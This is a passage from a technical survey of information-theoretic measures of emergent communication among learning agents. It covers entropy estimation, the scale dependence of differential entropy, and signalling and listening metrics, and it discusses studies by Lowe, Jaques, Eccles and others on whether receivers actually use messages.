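Drawing more samples is the best remedy when the simulator takes little compute to run. In one simulation, Ince and colleagues found the error negligible with 32 samples per input for each possible message. In the example with 16 messages, this means 512 samples per input and 8,192 in all, which reduces the expected error for the random sender to 0.02 bits.

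Corrections can fail badly when there are too few samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the simple subtraction to neural network activity. It changed the estimate by about 0.1 bits when samples were plentiful, but gave negative information, as low as −3.2 bits, when they were scarce. Information can't be negative, so this error is easy to detect. Other standard corrections also failed with scarce samples, but their results didn't look wrong.

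Correction is unnecessary when the only question is whether messages depend on the input at all. Ince and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimate for this test, because corrections add random variation and make a real link harder to detect. The uncorrected estimate must then exceed what chance would produce. For the random sender with 1,000 samples, it exceeds roughly 0.2 bits by chance about one time in twenty.

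### Large amounts of information are hard to certify

Suppose a method uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound must be correct 99% of the time whatever the true distribution is. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any such method will almost never report a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the limit is about 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million.

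The proof compares two codes. The first has an enormous number of rare messages. The second keeps the common messages and divides the remaining probability equally among a set of rare ones whose size is a modest multiple of N². In N samples from either code, hardly any rare message appears twice, for the same reason that a small group seldom includes two people with the same birthday. The samples therefore look alike, although the second code has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that is safe for the second code can't give a higher value than this for the first.

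The theorem matters for real-valued messages, which can carry a lot of information. Guaranteeing that their entropy is at least 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. But the theorem limits guaranteed minimums, and a designer who wants to show that messages are compact needs a maximum, which is much easier to get. The designer can fit any probability model q to some recorded messages, then average −log₂ q(m) over new ones. Apart from sampling error, the result is never below the message entropy, because it is the average length of a code built from q.

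### Differential entropy and its dependence on scale

For a real-valued message, the usual substitute for entropy replaces the sum over messages with an integral over a probability density:

$$h(m) = -\int p(m)\,\log_2 p(m)\,dm.$$

The differential entropy of a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which is 2.05 bits when σ = 1. Sending a value drawn from this distribution exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the differential entropy is not the length of a message, even though it is measured in bits.

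Any actual transmission rounds. If the sender rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, the result is a discrete symbol with an ordinary entropy, and for small steps

$$H(m^{\Delta}) \approx h(m) - \log_2 \Delta.$$

With steps of 0.01, −log₂ Δ is 6.64, so the unit-variance Gaussian needs about 8.7 bits. Each halving of the step adds one bit for every component of the vector. Differential entropy omits the −log₂ Δ term and can be negative.

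Now let the sender divide every message by 10, 100 or 1,000 before sending it:

| Standard deviation | Differential entropy, bits | Entropy after rounding to 0.01, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | −1.27 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | −7.92 | 0.0 |

If the channel passes real numbers at unlimited precision, all four senders are equally informative, because the receiver can multiply by the right factor and recover the original message. Differential entropy still falls by 3.32 bits with each tenfold shrinking. If the channel rounds to 0.01, however, shrinking the messages does lose information, and the last sender transmits almost only zeros.

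The number of bits needed depends on the size of the messages relative to the smallest difference that survives. Charalambous and colleagues give the classical formula, in which a Gaussian source with variance σ², reproduced with an average squared error of D, needs ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, or none if D is at least σ². With a variance of 1 and a tolerated error of 0.01, this is 3.3 bits. The result doesn't change if the variance and the tolerated error shrink by the same factor. But if the messages become ten times smaller and the tolerated error stays the same, the variance falls to 0.01 and no bits are needed.

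A network can shrink its outputs by adjusting one layer of weights, and the receiving network can scale them back up just as easily. A fall in differential entropy during training is therefore poor evidence of compression unless the noise or rounding stays fixed.

### When the mutual information is infinite

Mutual information doesn't have this problem, because rescaling either variable leaves it unchanged, but it can be infinite. Suppose the sender observes a position x between 0 and 1 and sends x/2. The receiver can recover x to every decimal place, so the message carries infinitely many bits.

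Real networks do essentially the same thing. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, show that if the input is continuous and the network is deterministic, with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, the information between the input and any layer is infinite. Narrow layers don't help, since arbitrarily small variations in a few numbers can encode the whole input. If the input instead comes from a finite list, the information equals the entropy of the list for almost any setting of the weights. Either way, training has no effect on the figure. (Networks with ReLU activations, which turn every negative number into zero, are an exception. They can merge different inputs, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) shows that their information can be finite.)

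Earlier researchers had nevertheless published curves in which this information fell during training. They had estimated it by sorting each neuron's output into bins and counting. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation for a network with 4,096 possible inputs. With small bins, the curves approached 12 bits, the entropy of the inputs. Only larger bins produced the rise and fall. The binned estimate had tracked clustering, because as training went on, the outputs for inputs of the same class moved closer together and more often shared a bin.

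In the four-object game, the entropy estimate depends heavily on the bins. Suppose the sender transmits −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 or 0.9 for the four objects. With bins 0.25 wide, centred on multiples of 0.25, each object has its own bin and the estimate is 2 bits. If the sender divides its messages by ten, all four fall into the bin around zero and the estimate is 0 bits, although a receiver that gets the exact numbers can still tell the objects apart.

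One way to get a meaningful number is to measure the information a message carries about something finite, such as the correct answer. That information can't exceed the entropy of the answer, so I(colour; m) is at most 1 bit in the four-object game, however precise the vector. Another way is to make the rounding part of the system. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that in a network that computes with low-precision numbers, the information can be calculated exactly, and the bins come from the network rather than the researcher.

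The third is to add random noise to the messages, as Duan and colleagues do by design. Goldfeld and colleagues say the noise must be part of the network's operation, in training and in use, so that the measured information is what later layers receive. In a network that classified handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or less hardly changed the number of errors (about 50), but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200.

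Mutual information between long vectors is hard to estimate even when it is finite. Researchers now often train a neural network to distinguish true pairs of message and input from mismatched ones, then estimate the information from how well the network does. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tested such estimators on pairs of 500-component vectors that shared 4 bits. When the shared information depended on only 10 hidden factors, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate, but when it was spread over 500 factors, even 100,000 samples were too few. Trained message vectors may often depend on few factors, because a long vector can hold a simple code, but this isn't guaranteed.

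InfoNCE, a popular estimator, can't give an estimate above the logarithm of its batch size. With 128 examples per batch the limit is 7 bits, so a result near 7 bits may reflect that limit rather than the messages. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend splitting the data into smaller and smaller parts, extrapolating the estimates to an infinite sample, and reporting failure if they don't fall on a straight line.

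### The Gaussian upper bound

Wang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, who train agents with a charge on information, wanted to know whether messages would fit a channel of limited bandwidth. They derive a limit of

$$h(m) \le \frac{2B\log_2 K}{n} + d\,\log_2\Delta,$$

where B is the bandwidth in hertz, K the number of signal levels, n the number of messages per second and d the number of components in each. The first term is the number of bits available per message, and the second converts it to differential entropy. Suppose a channel allows 200 bits per message and agents send 32 numbers rounded to 0.01. The limit is then 200 − 213, or about −13 bits, which looks absurd only if one forgets that differential entropy leaves out the rounding.

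To check messages against the limit, Wang and colleagues keep a record of past messages and compute their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each component and how each pair varies together. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy, so

$$h(m) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big((2\pi e)^d\,|\Sigma|\big),$$

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. If the right-hand side is within the limit, the messages fit whatever their distribution.

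The bound needs no model of the messages. It also reflects some repetition, since the determinant shrinks when components are correlated. But it can be very loose. Suppose a one-component message is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its variance is about 1, so the bound is 2.05 bits, while the true differential entropy is −3.60 bits. The bound is least informative when messages fall into tight clusters, as one would expect from agents that have settled on something like symbols.

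The bound is also hard to estimate from recorded messages. The proposition assumes that the mean and covariance are known and that messages are independent draws from one distribution. During training the code keeps changing, so a long record mixes old messages with new ones. In a short record, the estimated determinant is too small on average. For Gaussian messages with 48 components, the estimated bound is about 10 bits too low with 100 recorded messages and about 0.9 bits too low with 1,000. The estimated upper bound can then fall below the true entropy. *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (2013) gives a correction that works when there are at least as many samples as components. With fewer samples, the determinant is zero and the bound is minus infinity. The same happens if one component never changes, however much information the others carry.

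The scale problem also arises at execution. Wang and colleagues simulated a narrower channel with a layer that reduces the variance of the messages, and agents trained without any limit then did badly. The layer may have destroyed information, or the receivers may not have learned to read messages on a smaller scale. The reduced variance would correspond to a definite number of bits only if fixed rounding or noise were applied after the layer.

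### Counting rounded messages

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Low Entropy Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue against modeling messages as a single Gaussian, which may be far from their real distribution, and against targeting differential entropy, since modern systems round everything before sending it. They keep every message component between −1 and 1, round it to steps of 0.25, and send the rounded value, which has nine possible levels. They compute each component's entropy from how often each level occurs, then add up these entropies.

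Because the receivers get the rounded numbers, shrinking the messages does lose information here, and the measure reflects this loss. The total still depends on the rounding step, so totals from studies with different steps aren't comparable. Rounding to 0.01 instead could add as much as 4.6 bits per component.

Adding up the entropies of the individual components avoids the sampling problem, because it is much easier to estimate the frequencies of nine levels than those of 9¹²⁸ possible vectors. However, the sum includes any repetition between components, so it is only an upper bound on the message entropy. This sum is unrelated to component entropy, which compares the sizes of the components within a single message. Yu and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm, so their totals may be in bits or nats, but percentage reductions are the same in both.

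Their method, DisEM, trains the agents to lower this entropy. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this, because a small change in a message usually leaves the counts unchanged and occasionally makes them jump. DisEM instead uses a substitute gradient, which pushes a value between the centres of two neighbouring levels towards the level that more messages fall into. Yu and colleagues train the agents normally before switching this on.

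They added DisEM to two existing systems, IC3Net with 128 components per message and TarMAC with 48. In Treasure Hunt, agents must tell others the location of a treasure that only they can locate. In Predator Prey, agents search a grid for a fixed target. Traffic Junction is a version of the road junction described earlier. Each result is the average of five training runs.

| Task and system | Entropy, original | Entropy, DisEM | Performance, original | Performance, DisEM |
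|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure Hunt, 3 agents, IC3Net | 139 | 15 | 8.3 steps | 9.0 steps |
| Treasure Hunt, 6 agents, TarMAC | 72 | 15 | 21.0 steps | 22.8 steps |
| Predator Prey, 5 agents, IC3Net | 122 | 27 | 16.5 steps | 16.3 steps |
| Traffic Junction, 5 cars, IC3Net | 141 | 83 | 87% success | 85% success |
| Traffic Junction, 5 cars, TarMAC | 27 | 27 | 77% success | 74% success |

Reductions in the first two tasks were between 76% and 90%, with little loss of performance. Results in Traffic Junction were less consistent, and DisEM changed nothing in the last row. An earlier method that reduces differential entropy generally reduced performance more. In Treasure Hunt with six agents and IC3Net, it raised the number of steps from 24.4 to 42.9, compared with 24.1 for DisEM.

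A sum makes it hard to judge how much of this is genuine compression. Locating a treasure to within a hundredth of the field in each direction takes about 13 bits, so the original total of 139 probably includes a lot of repetition. DisEM may have removed copies that a joint measure would not have counted.

A simpler way to save bandwidth is to send fewer numbers in each message. Yu and colleagues trained IC3Net on both versions of Predator Prey with several message lengths, with and without DisEM. Shorter messages lowered the entropy, but adding DisEM gave a better combination of low entropy and few steps. DisEM slowed the agents slightly in the smaller version but not in the larger one.

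That comparison favours DisEM in one respect, because it scores both methods by entropy. Low entropy saves bandwidth only if the sender has a code that exploits it, whereas a shorter message needs no such code. A component with nine levels takes 4 bits in a plain format, so 128 components take 512 bits whether their total entropy is 139 bits or 15. Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codewords, still uses at least 1 bit per component if it encodes them one at a time, or at least 128 bits in total. Getting near 15 bits would require encoding many components together, but a message of 16 components would take only 64 bits in the plain format.

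## Whether the receiver uses the information

All the measures so far describe messages, not what the receiver does with them, so a code can be informative and compact without affecting the receiver's behavior. In Guess Number, when the receiver could already see the whole number, the agents' messages carried information about it, but shuffling them barely changed accuracy.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide communication into two requirements. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a receiver's behaviour changes when the message changes. Formally, a receiver with observation o and policy π listens if some message m exists for which

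$$\lVert \pi(o,0) - \pi(o,m) \rVert > 0,$$

where 0 is an empty message and the distance compares the courses of action that the receiver would be expected to follow. Nearly any two networks joined by a channel will meet both definitions slightly, so what matters is the amount.

Signalling and listening can each occur without the other. In the four-object game, where the receiver has to name the colour, consider three pairs of agents that use only the symbols A and B:

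| Sender | Receiver | H(m), bits | I(object; m), bits | Effect of message on answer, bits | Colour named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour code | Answers "red" to A, "blue" to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Colour code | Always answers "red" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | Answers "red" to A, "blue" to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The effect on the answer is the mutual information between message and answer when an experimenter gives the receiver messages A and B equally often. All three pairs have the same message entropy, although the pair in the middle row signals without listening and the pair in the bottom row listens without signalling.

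### Five common measures

**Message entropy.** Researchers often compute the entropy of a sender's messages for a given input and take a low value as a sign that the sender has settled on a code. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review, gives this interpretation and lists ten papers that report the measure. Lowe and colleagues argue that entropy shows neither signalling nor listening. A sender that always outputs the same symbol has zero entropy and signals nothing, and the formula doesn't include the receiver. High entropy isn't evidence either, since a sender that chooses symbols at random also produces it. However, if a sender is known to be deterministic, H(m) equals I(x;m), so any entropy above zero does show signalling, though not listening.

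**Speaker consistency.** This is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

$$SC = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

It measures signalling, and it is zero for an agent that always does the same thing. It can also be zero for an agent that signals well, if its messages describe what it saw and not what it is about to do. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a normalised version based on how predictable the action is from the message and the message from the action. If that score covers only symbols and actions that occur, an agent that always takes one action and always sends one symbol gets the maximum score even though its messages convey nothing, because its action and message predict each other perfectly.

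**Context independence.** This measures how closely single symbols line up with single concepts, such as colours. For each concept c, let m_c be the message that most strongly indicates it, meaning the one with the highest p(c|m). Then, averaging over the set of concepts C,

$$CI = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(m_c\mid c)\,p(c\mid m_c).$$

With red and blue as the concepts, the colour code in the four-object game scores 1. The whole-object code scores 0.5 because it has different symbols for square and round red objects. The constant code also scores 0.5, because every red object gets its one symbol but only half the objects with that symbol are red. Synonyms therefore lower the score, and the scores mean little without a baseline from a code that carries no information.

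**Instantaneous coordination.** The formula is the same as for speaker consistency, except that a is now the *other* agent's next action. It is aimed at listening, but it pools all situations before computing the probabilities, and that can hide listening completely. Lowe and colleagues give the example of two agents in a game with random payoffs. One truthfully announces its action and the other picks the best reply. In some games the best reply to the announcement is action 1, and in others it is action 2. Every reply depends on the message, but over many games each message precedes each action equally often, so instantaneous coordination is zero on average. (The exclusive-or case with two senders has the same structure, with the payoffs in place of the second message.)

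**Causal influence of communication**, or CIC. Here the researcher intervenes. In each test game, the observation o stays fixed while the researcher feeds the receiver every possible message in turn and records its action probabilities p(a|o,m). The influence in that game is

$$CIC(o) = \sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a\mid o,m)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m')\,p(a\mid o,m')},$$

and the final value is the average over games. Because the comparison takes place within one game, the truthful announcements in the example above now count as influential.

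Lowe and colleagues' algorithm takes the weights p(m) from the sender's own probabilities in that game. A fully trained sender often has only one message it would send there. That message then gets all the weight, and the formula gives zero even if the receiver acts on every symbol. Weighting all messages equally avoids this, but it also counts reactions to messages that the sender would never send.

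| Measure | What it relates | Evidence of | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message entropy | Messages only | Neither, unless the sender is deterministic | Constant and random senders |
| Speaker consistency | Message and sender's next action | Signalling | Messages about anything else |
| Context independence | Message and concept | Signalling | Codes with synonyms |
| Instantaneous coordination | Message and receiver's next action, pooled | Listening | Replies that depend on the situation |
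| Causal influence | Message and receiver's next action, within one situation | Listening | Effects that appear later |

Researchers don't use these names consistently. The 2026 paper *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses "speaker consistency" for the cosine similarity of messages sent on the same type of event, and "positive listening" for the reward gained by switching communication on. Peters and colleagues see such gaps between concepts and metrics as a recurring problem in the field.

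### Messages that look meaningful and do nothing

Lowe and colleagues built a setting in which signalling appears without listening. Two agents play a matrix game, in which each picks an action and has a table giving its reward for every pair of actions. Before acting, each agent sends one symbol, which has no direct effect on the rewards. Both agents see both reward tables and both messages. The tables had 2, 4 or 8 actions per player, and the channel had 4, 6 or 10 symbols.

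When the payoff tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. They settled on one action or, in purely competitive games, cycled through several. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random in every round to make each agent less sure of what the other would do.

The agents now appeared to communicate. With two actions per player, speaker consistency was about 0.19. It was 0.001 for random messages, so sampling bias was negligible. Compared with random messages, the agents' messages had higher context independence (0.41 against 0.14) and lower entropy. Plots of the policies showed one agent clearly announcing its next action.

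Lowe and colleagues tested this by scrambling the channel. Throughout training, each agent received a random symbol in place of the one its partner had sent, so no message could affect anything. They also trained agents whose message output stayed at its random starting weights, and agents that used separate networks for acting and for speaking. Speaker consistency in each case was as follows:

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
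|---|---|---|---|
| Working messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages didn't change speaker consistency beyond the noise between runs. It didn't affect reward either, which was 1.43 with working messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones in the 2×2 games. Speaker consistency came from the design of the network. In the standard design, the same layers feed both the action output and the message output. To choose actions well, these layers must represent games differently when they call for different actions. The message output uses the same representations, so even with random weights it tends to give those games different symbols. With separate networks, speaker consistency nearly vanished, although in the 4×4 games it was still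 0.124, about a quarter of the original value.

That explains why the messages correlated with actions, but a partner could still have learned to exploit an accidental correlation. To find out why it didn't, Lowe and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict the other agent's action. The probes were barely less accurate without the other agent's message. Both agents could see both reward tables, which already contained the information in the message. In the terms used for Guess Number, the messages repeated the receiver's side information.

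The same pattern appeared when agents remembered the last five rounds and trained with a different learning algorithm. Lowe and colleagues expect this failure to be possible wherever agents use the same network layers for acting and speaking, which is a frequent choice in reinforcement learning. They don't claim that the failure is common.

### Influence values that don't start at zero

Lowe and colleagues also measured causal influence directly over 1,000 test games. They report the minimum value for each game size, which occurs when changing the message has no effect on the action, and count the games within 2% of that minimum.

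| Size of game | Reported minimum | Average | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

Mutual information should be zero when the message has no effect, but these minimums equal ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the natural logarithms of the number of symbols available. They can't be information about the action. In the 2×2 games, for example, the minimum is 1.386 nats, or 2 bits, but a choice between two actions has at most 1 bit of entropy. Dividing by the message probability once too often, with all messages weighted equally, would add exactly this constant to every value.

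Subtracting the constant leaves an average influence of about 0.03 bits in the 2×2 games, 0.01 bits in the 4×4 games and zero to three decimal places in the 8×8 games. The 2% margin is 2% of the inflated minimum, so it admits games with up to 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07 bits of real influence, respectively. These amounts are still small, so the conclusion stands that the messages had almost no effect overall. However, about a tenth of the 2×2 games lay above the margin, and the average is consistent with an influence of up to about 0.3 bits in those games.

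Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. Higher reward with the channel is good evidence of both signalling and listening, but the lack of a rise proves little, because agents may coordinate by convention instead. They advise against relying on switching the channel off after training to see whether reward falls, since networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, including a row of zeros where messages used to be. They also suggest checking the weights that connect incoming messages to the receiver's first layer. If these are all zero, the receiver can't be listening. But in the matrix games, the agents ignored the messages even though these weights were about as large as the weights for the payoffs.

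### Tests of newer systems

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a 6 by 6 grid, with a one-bit message at each step. After training, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving 0 and 4.5% of the time after receiving 1. The paper concluded that messages systematically influenced behaviour. But if the two messages were equally common, the full table of action probabilities gives only about 0.025 bits of mutual information between message and action. Both agents also saw the whole grid, so their positions could have caused both one agent's message and the other's move.

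Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and in a harder version where agents saw only nearby cells, it fell from 31.9% to 30.3%. These drops are so small that they are better evidence that the messages mattered little, though the researchers take them as confirmation that the agents use the messages.

Language models are an interesting case because they can already read. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before acting, the agents exchanged sequences of ten numbers with no agreed meaning. The instructions told them to send the numbers as a message in one condition and to output random numbers in another. In a third, a computer program injected random numbers.

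Entropy separated the conditions well. Injected numbers had close to the maximum entropy, while numbers sent as messages were far more concentrated, often on values from the payoff table. In one game, where mutual cooperation paid 3 and successful defection paid 5, the most common exchange was ten 3s from the cooperative agent and ten 5s from the selfish one.

To test listening, Buscemi and colleagues computed the mutual information between an agent's action and the most frequent number it had received, and compared it with the values after shuffling messages between runs. In games played once, the link was significant in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game and personalities for numbers sent as messages, in 23 of 57 for numbers that agents had only been asked to make random, and in none of 53 for injected numbers. In single games, the instruction to communicate therefore changed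 the entropy of the messages without making receivers any more sensitive to them. When the same pair played ten rounds, the instruction seemed to matter. The link was significant in 29 of 69 combinations for numbers sent as messages, against 12 of 63 for requested random numbers and 3 of 61 for injected ones. Repeated play is a less clean test because the agents also see each other's earlier moves and messages.

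This is still an observed correlation, and the order of play allows another explanation. The second agent wrote its numbers after reading the first agent's. If the first agent's numbers reflect the action it already favors, and the second agent echoes them, the first agent's action will correlate with the message it receives even if it ignores that message. Injected noise can't rule this out, because the noise doesn't depend on the first agent's numbers.

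*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studies language models that pass internal numerical states to each other instead of text. Zhang and Emu replaced the sender's message just before it reached the receiver, with either nothing, a message about a different problem from the same test, or a message that the receiver had generated for itself with the same amount of computation. The gain in accuracy from communicating is exactly the change from getting a message about the wrong problem instead of none, plus the further change from getting a message about the right problem. The table gives both changes in percentage points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model on two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school-level) and MATH-500 (competition-level).

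| Test and model | Total effect | Any message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the top row, the presence of a message hurt the receiver's performance and the content repaired most of the damage, so the total is close to zero. In the bottom row, the total is positive, but a message about some other problem would have brought most of the gain. The tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, and the 1.88-point effect can't be told apart from zero.

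Useful content also doesn't have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, the smaller model did no better with the sender's message than with one it had generated itself. The receiver's sensitivity to a message also did not predict whether the message helped. In some GSM8K runs, changing the message greatly altered the receiver's first-word probabilities, but accuracy did not improve overall. On MATH-500, accuracy rose in runs where those probabilities hardly moved. As a measure of whether communication helped, CIC would rank these cases in the wrong order.

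Deleting messages is a cruder intervention. *MUTE* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to unlearn communication without losing reward, deleted 10% to 100% of messages in ten cooperative tasks. On several of them, the win rates of existing methods collapsed once more than 20–30% of messages were missing. Those agents depended on their channel, but as Lowe and colleagues warn, a network that has never encountered missing messages may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the content is lost.

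Agents can even signal, listen and succeed while disagreeing about what the signals mean. In the 2025 study *Successful Misunderstandings*, pairs of agents learned to coordinate perfectly with close to the fewest signals necessary, but in about 40% of the experiments the two agents used the signals in exactly opposite ways. Pairs whose interpretations didn't match couldn't adapt to a new partner. None of the five measures would detect this, because each covers only one sender and one receiver at a time.

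### Rewarding influence

If agents often fail to use a channel, one response is to turn the measures into training signals. Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for changing what others do. Agent k's influence reward at time t is

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j\ne k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_t^j\mid m_{t-1}^k, s_t^j)\;\big\|\;p(a_t^j\mid s_t^j)\,\big].$$

Here s is what agent j sees, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The left distribution describes how j acts given the message it received, and the right one averages over the messages it might have received. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the message and j's action given s, so it is very nearly CIC used as a reward.

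Jaques and colleagues tested it in two games where five agents each earn their own reward for collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chooses messages. The part that chooses actions was trained only on the reward for apples, so a receiver gained nothing by reacting to a useless message. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence gained this way must carry useful information.

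Agents rewarded for influencing others through messages reached a final collective reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, against 89 and 485 for ordinary agents. Agents with the same channel but no influence reward also did worse for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the part of each agent that chose messages no reward from apples. Across 100 training runs with different settings, agents that others influenced more also tended to earn more (correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest), though runs that went well in general could produce the same pattern. The channel may not have been essential, because agents rewarded for influencing others through ordinary actions reached 190 and 1,073.

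Influence was also rare, exceeding its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination rose only in those steps, so pooling across time steps also hides listening.

### Rewarding signalling and listening separately

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, start by explaining why agents so often ignore a channel. If the sender's symbols are random, the receiver does best to ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them less random. Both agents can stay in this state indefinitely. The usual bonus for spread-out choices makes this worse by pushing the sender back towards random symbols.

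Their signalling loss rewards the sender for high mutual information between its message and everything it has experienced, x. Since I(x;m) = H(m) − H(m|x), this means making messages varied overall but predictable once x is known. Maximising the difference directly worked badly. At the best solutions the sender is completely deterministic, and there the slope that training follows becomes infinite. So they set a target for the conditional entropy and minimised

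$$L_{signal} = -\lambda\,H(m) + \big(H(m\mid x) - H_{target}\big)^2,$$

where λ sets how strongly the loss rewards varied messages. The target was typically half the maximum entropy.

The listening loss works on the receiver. A copy of its policy, run with zeros in place of all past messages, learns to predict what the receiver does on average. The loss then rewards the receiver for acting differently from that prediction:

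$$L_{listen} = -\sum_a \big|\,\pi(a\mid x) - \bar\pi(a\mid x')\,\big|,$$

where x' is the receiver's experience with the messages removed and π̄ is the prediction. Eccles and colleagues point out that most policies that do well on these losses earn little reward. The losses are there to get the channel into use, after which ordinary learning can find a good code.

In their first game, the sender sees one handwritten digit and chooses among 20 symbols. The receiver sees another digit and must name the sum of the two. A receiver that ignores the messages is right 10% of the time. Treasure Hunt is a longer game (not the one of the same name that Yu and colleagues used). One agent can see treasure at the end of one of four tunnels but can't reach it. The other can reach it but has to search for it. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents found a useful code, judged by whether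 they earned more reward than they could without one.

| Training signal | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt | Treasure Hunt, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

In the digit game, Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much reward each agent could gain from the channel, given the other's current behaviour. Without either loss, neither agent ever had much to gain. The signalling loss, which trains the sender, first raised what the receiver could gain, and the listening loss, which trains the receiver, first raised what the sender could gain.

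They also checked listening by intervention. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When they overrode the channel with that symbol, the searching agent reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. However, the code was poor because the first agent reported on only that tunnel, and the other still had to search the remaining three. The losses reliably started communication but often left the agents with a mediocre code.

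Eccles and colleagues also tried the influence reward, but it produced no successful runs in the digit game and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. They suggest that if the receiver's reactions are fixed, the messages that influence it most have nothing to do with what the sender sees. For example, the coin-tossing sender in the first table above has as much influence as the colour code because the receiver obeys both. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence must be useful, but this depends on the receiver having already learned to ignore noise. Such a receiver may also ignore a sender whose messages are just beginning to carry meaning.

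Later work has nevertheless kept influence as one term among several. Removing the influence term in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) almost doubled the number of interactions an agent needed to reach the same performance. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) pairs influence with a training signal for whether messages improve decisions, so that agents aren't rewarded for influence alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) distinguishes intact messages from damaged ones. It aims to strengthen the link between message and action for intact messages and to limit the harm from damaged ones. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the signalling reward to real-valued messages.

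The signalling reward has a drawback that doesn't show up in the success rates. In the digit game, the receiver needs to know which of ten digits the sender saw, which takes about 3.3 bits. Once the sender has a symbol for each digit, the loss still rewards more message entropy, up to the 4.3 bits that 20 symbols allow. The sender can add that extra bit only by using synonyms or by encoding something irrelevant, such as the style of the handwriting. Information bottleneck methods do the reverse and penalise I(x;m), which the signalling loss rewards. Penalising it from the start would make it even harder for the agents to escape the state in which both ignore the channel. Thomas and colleagues' schedule, which rewarded varied messages early in training and penalised them later, is one way to get the benefit of both.

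## Training with a price on information

An information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards success at the task and subtracts a penalty for each bit the message keeps about the sender's input, so the sender should drop information that improves the reward by less than the penalty. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the principle in 1999 as a general approach to compression, and researchers now apply it to agents' messages. Agents often develop compact codes without any penalty, as they did in Guess Number, so the important question is how much more compact the penalty makes them.

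### From a bandwidth limit to a price

Wang and colleagues derived such a price from the limits of a radio channel. Their method is IMAC, short for Informative Multi-Agent Communication.

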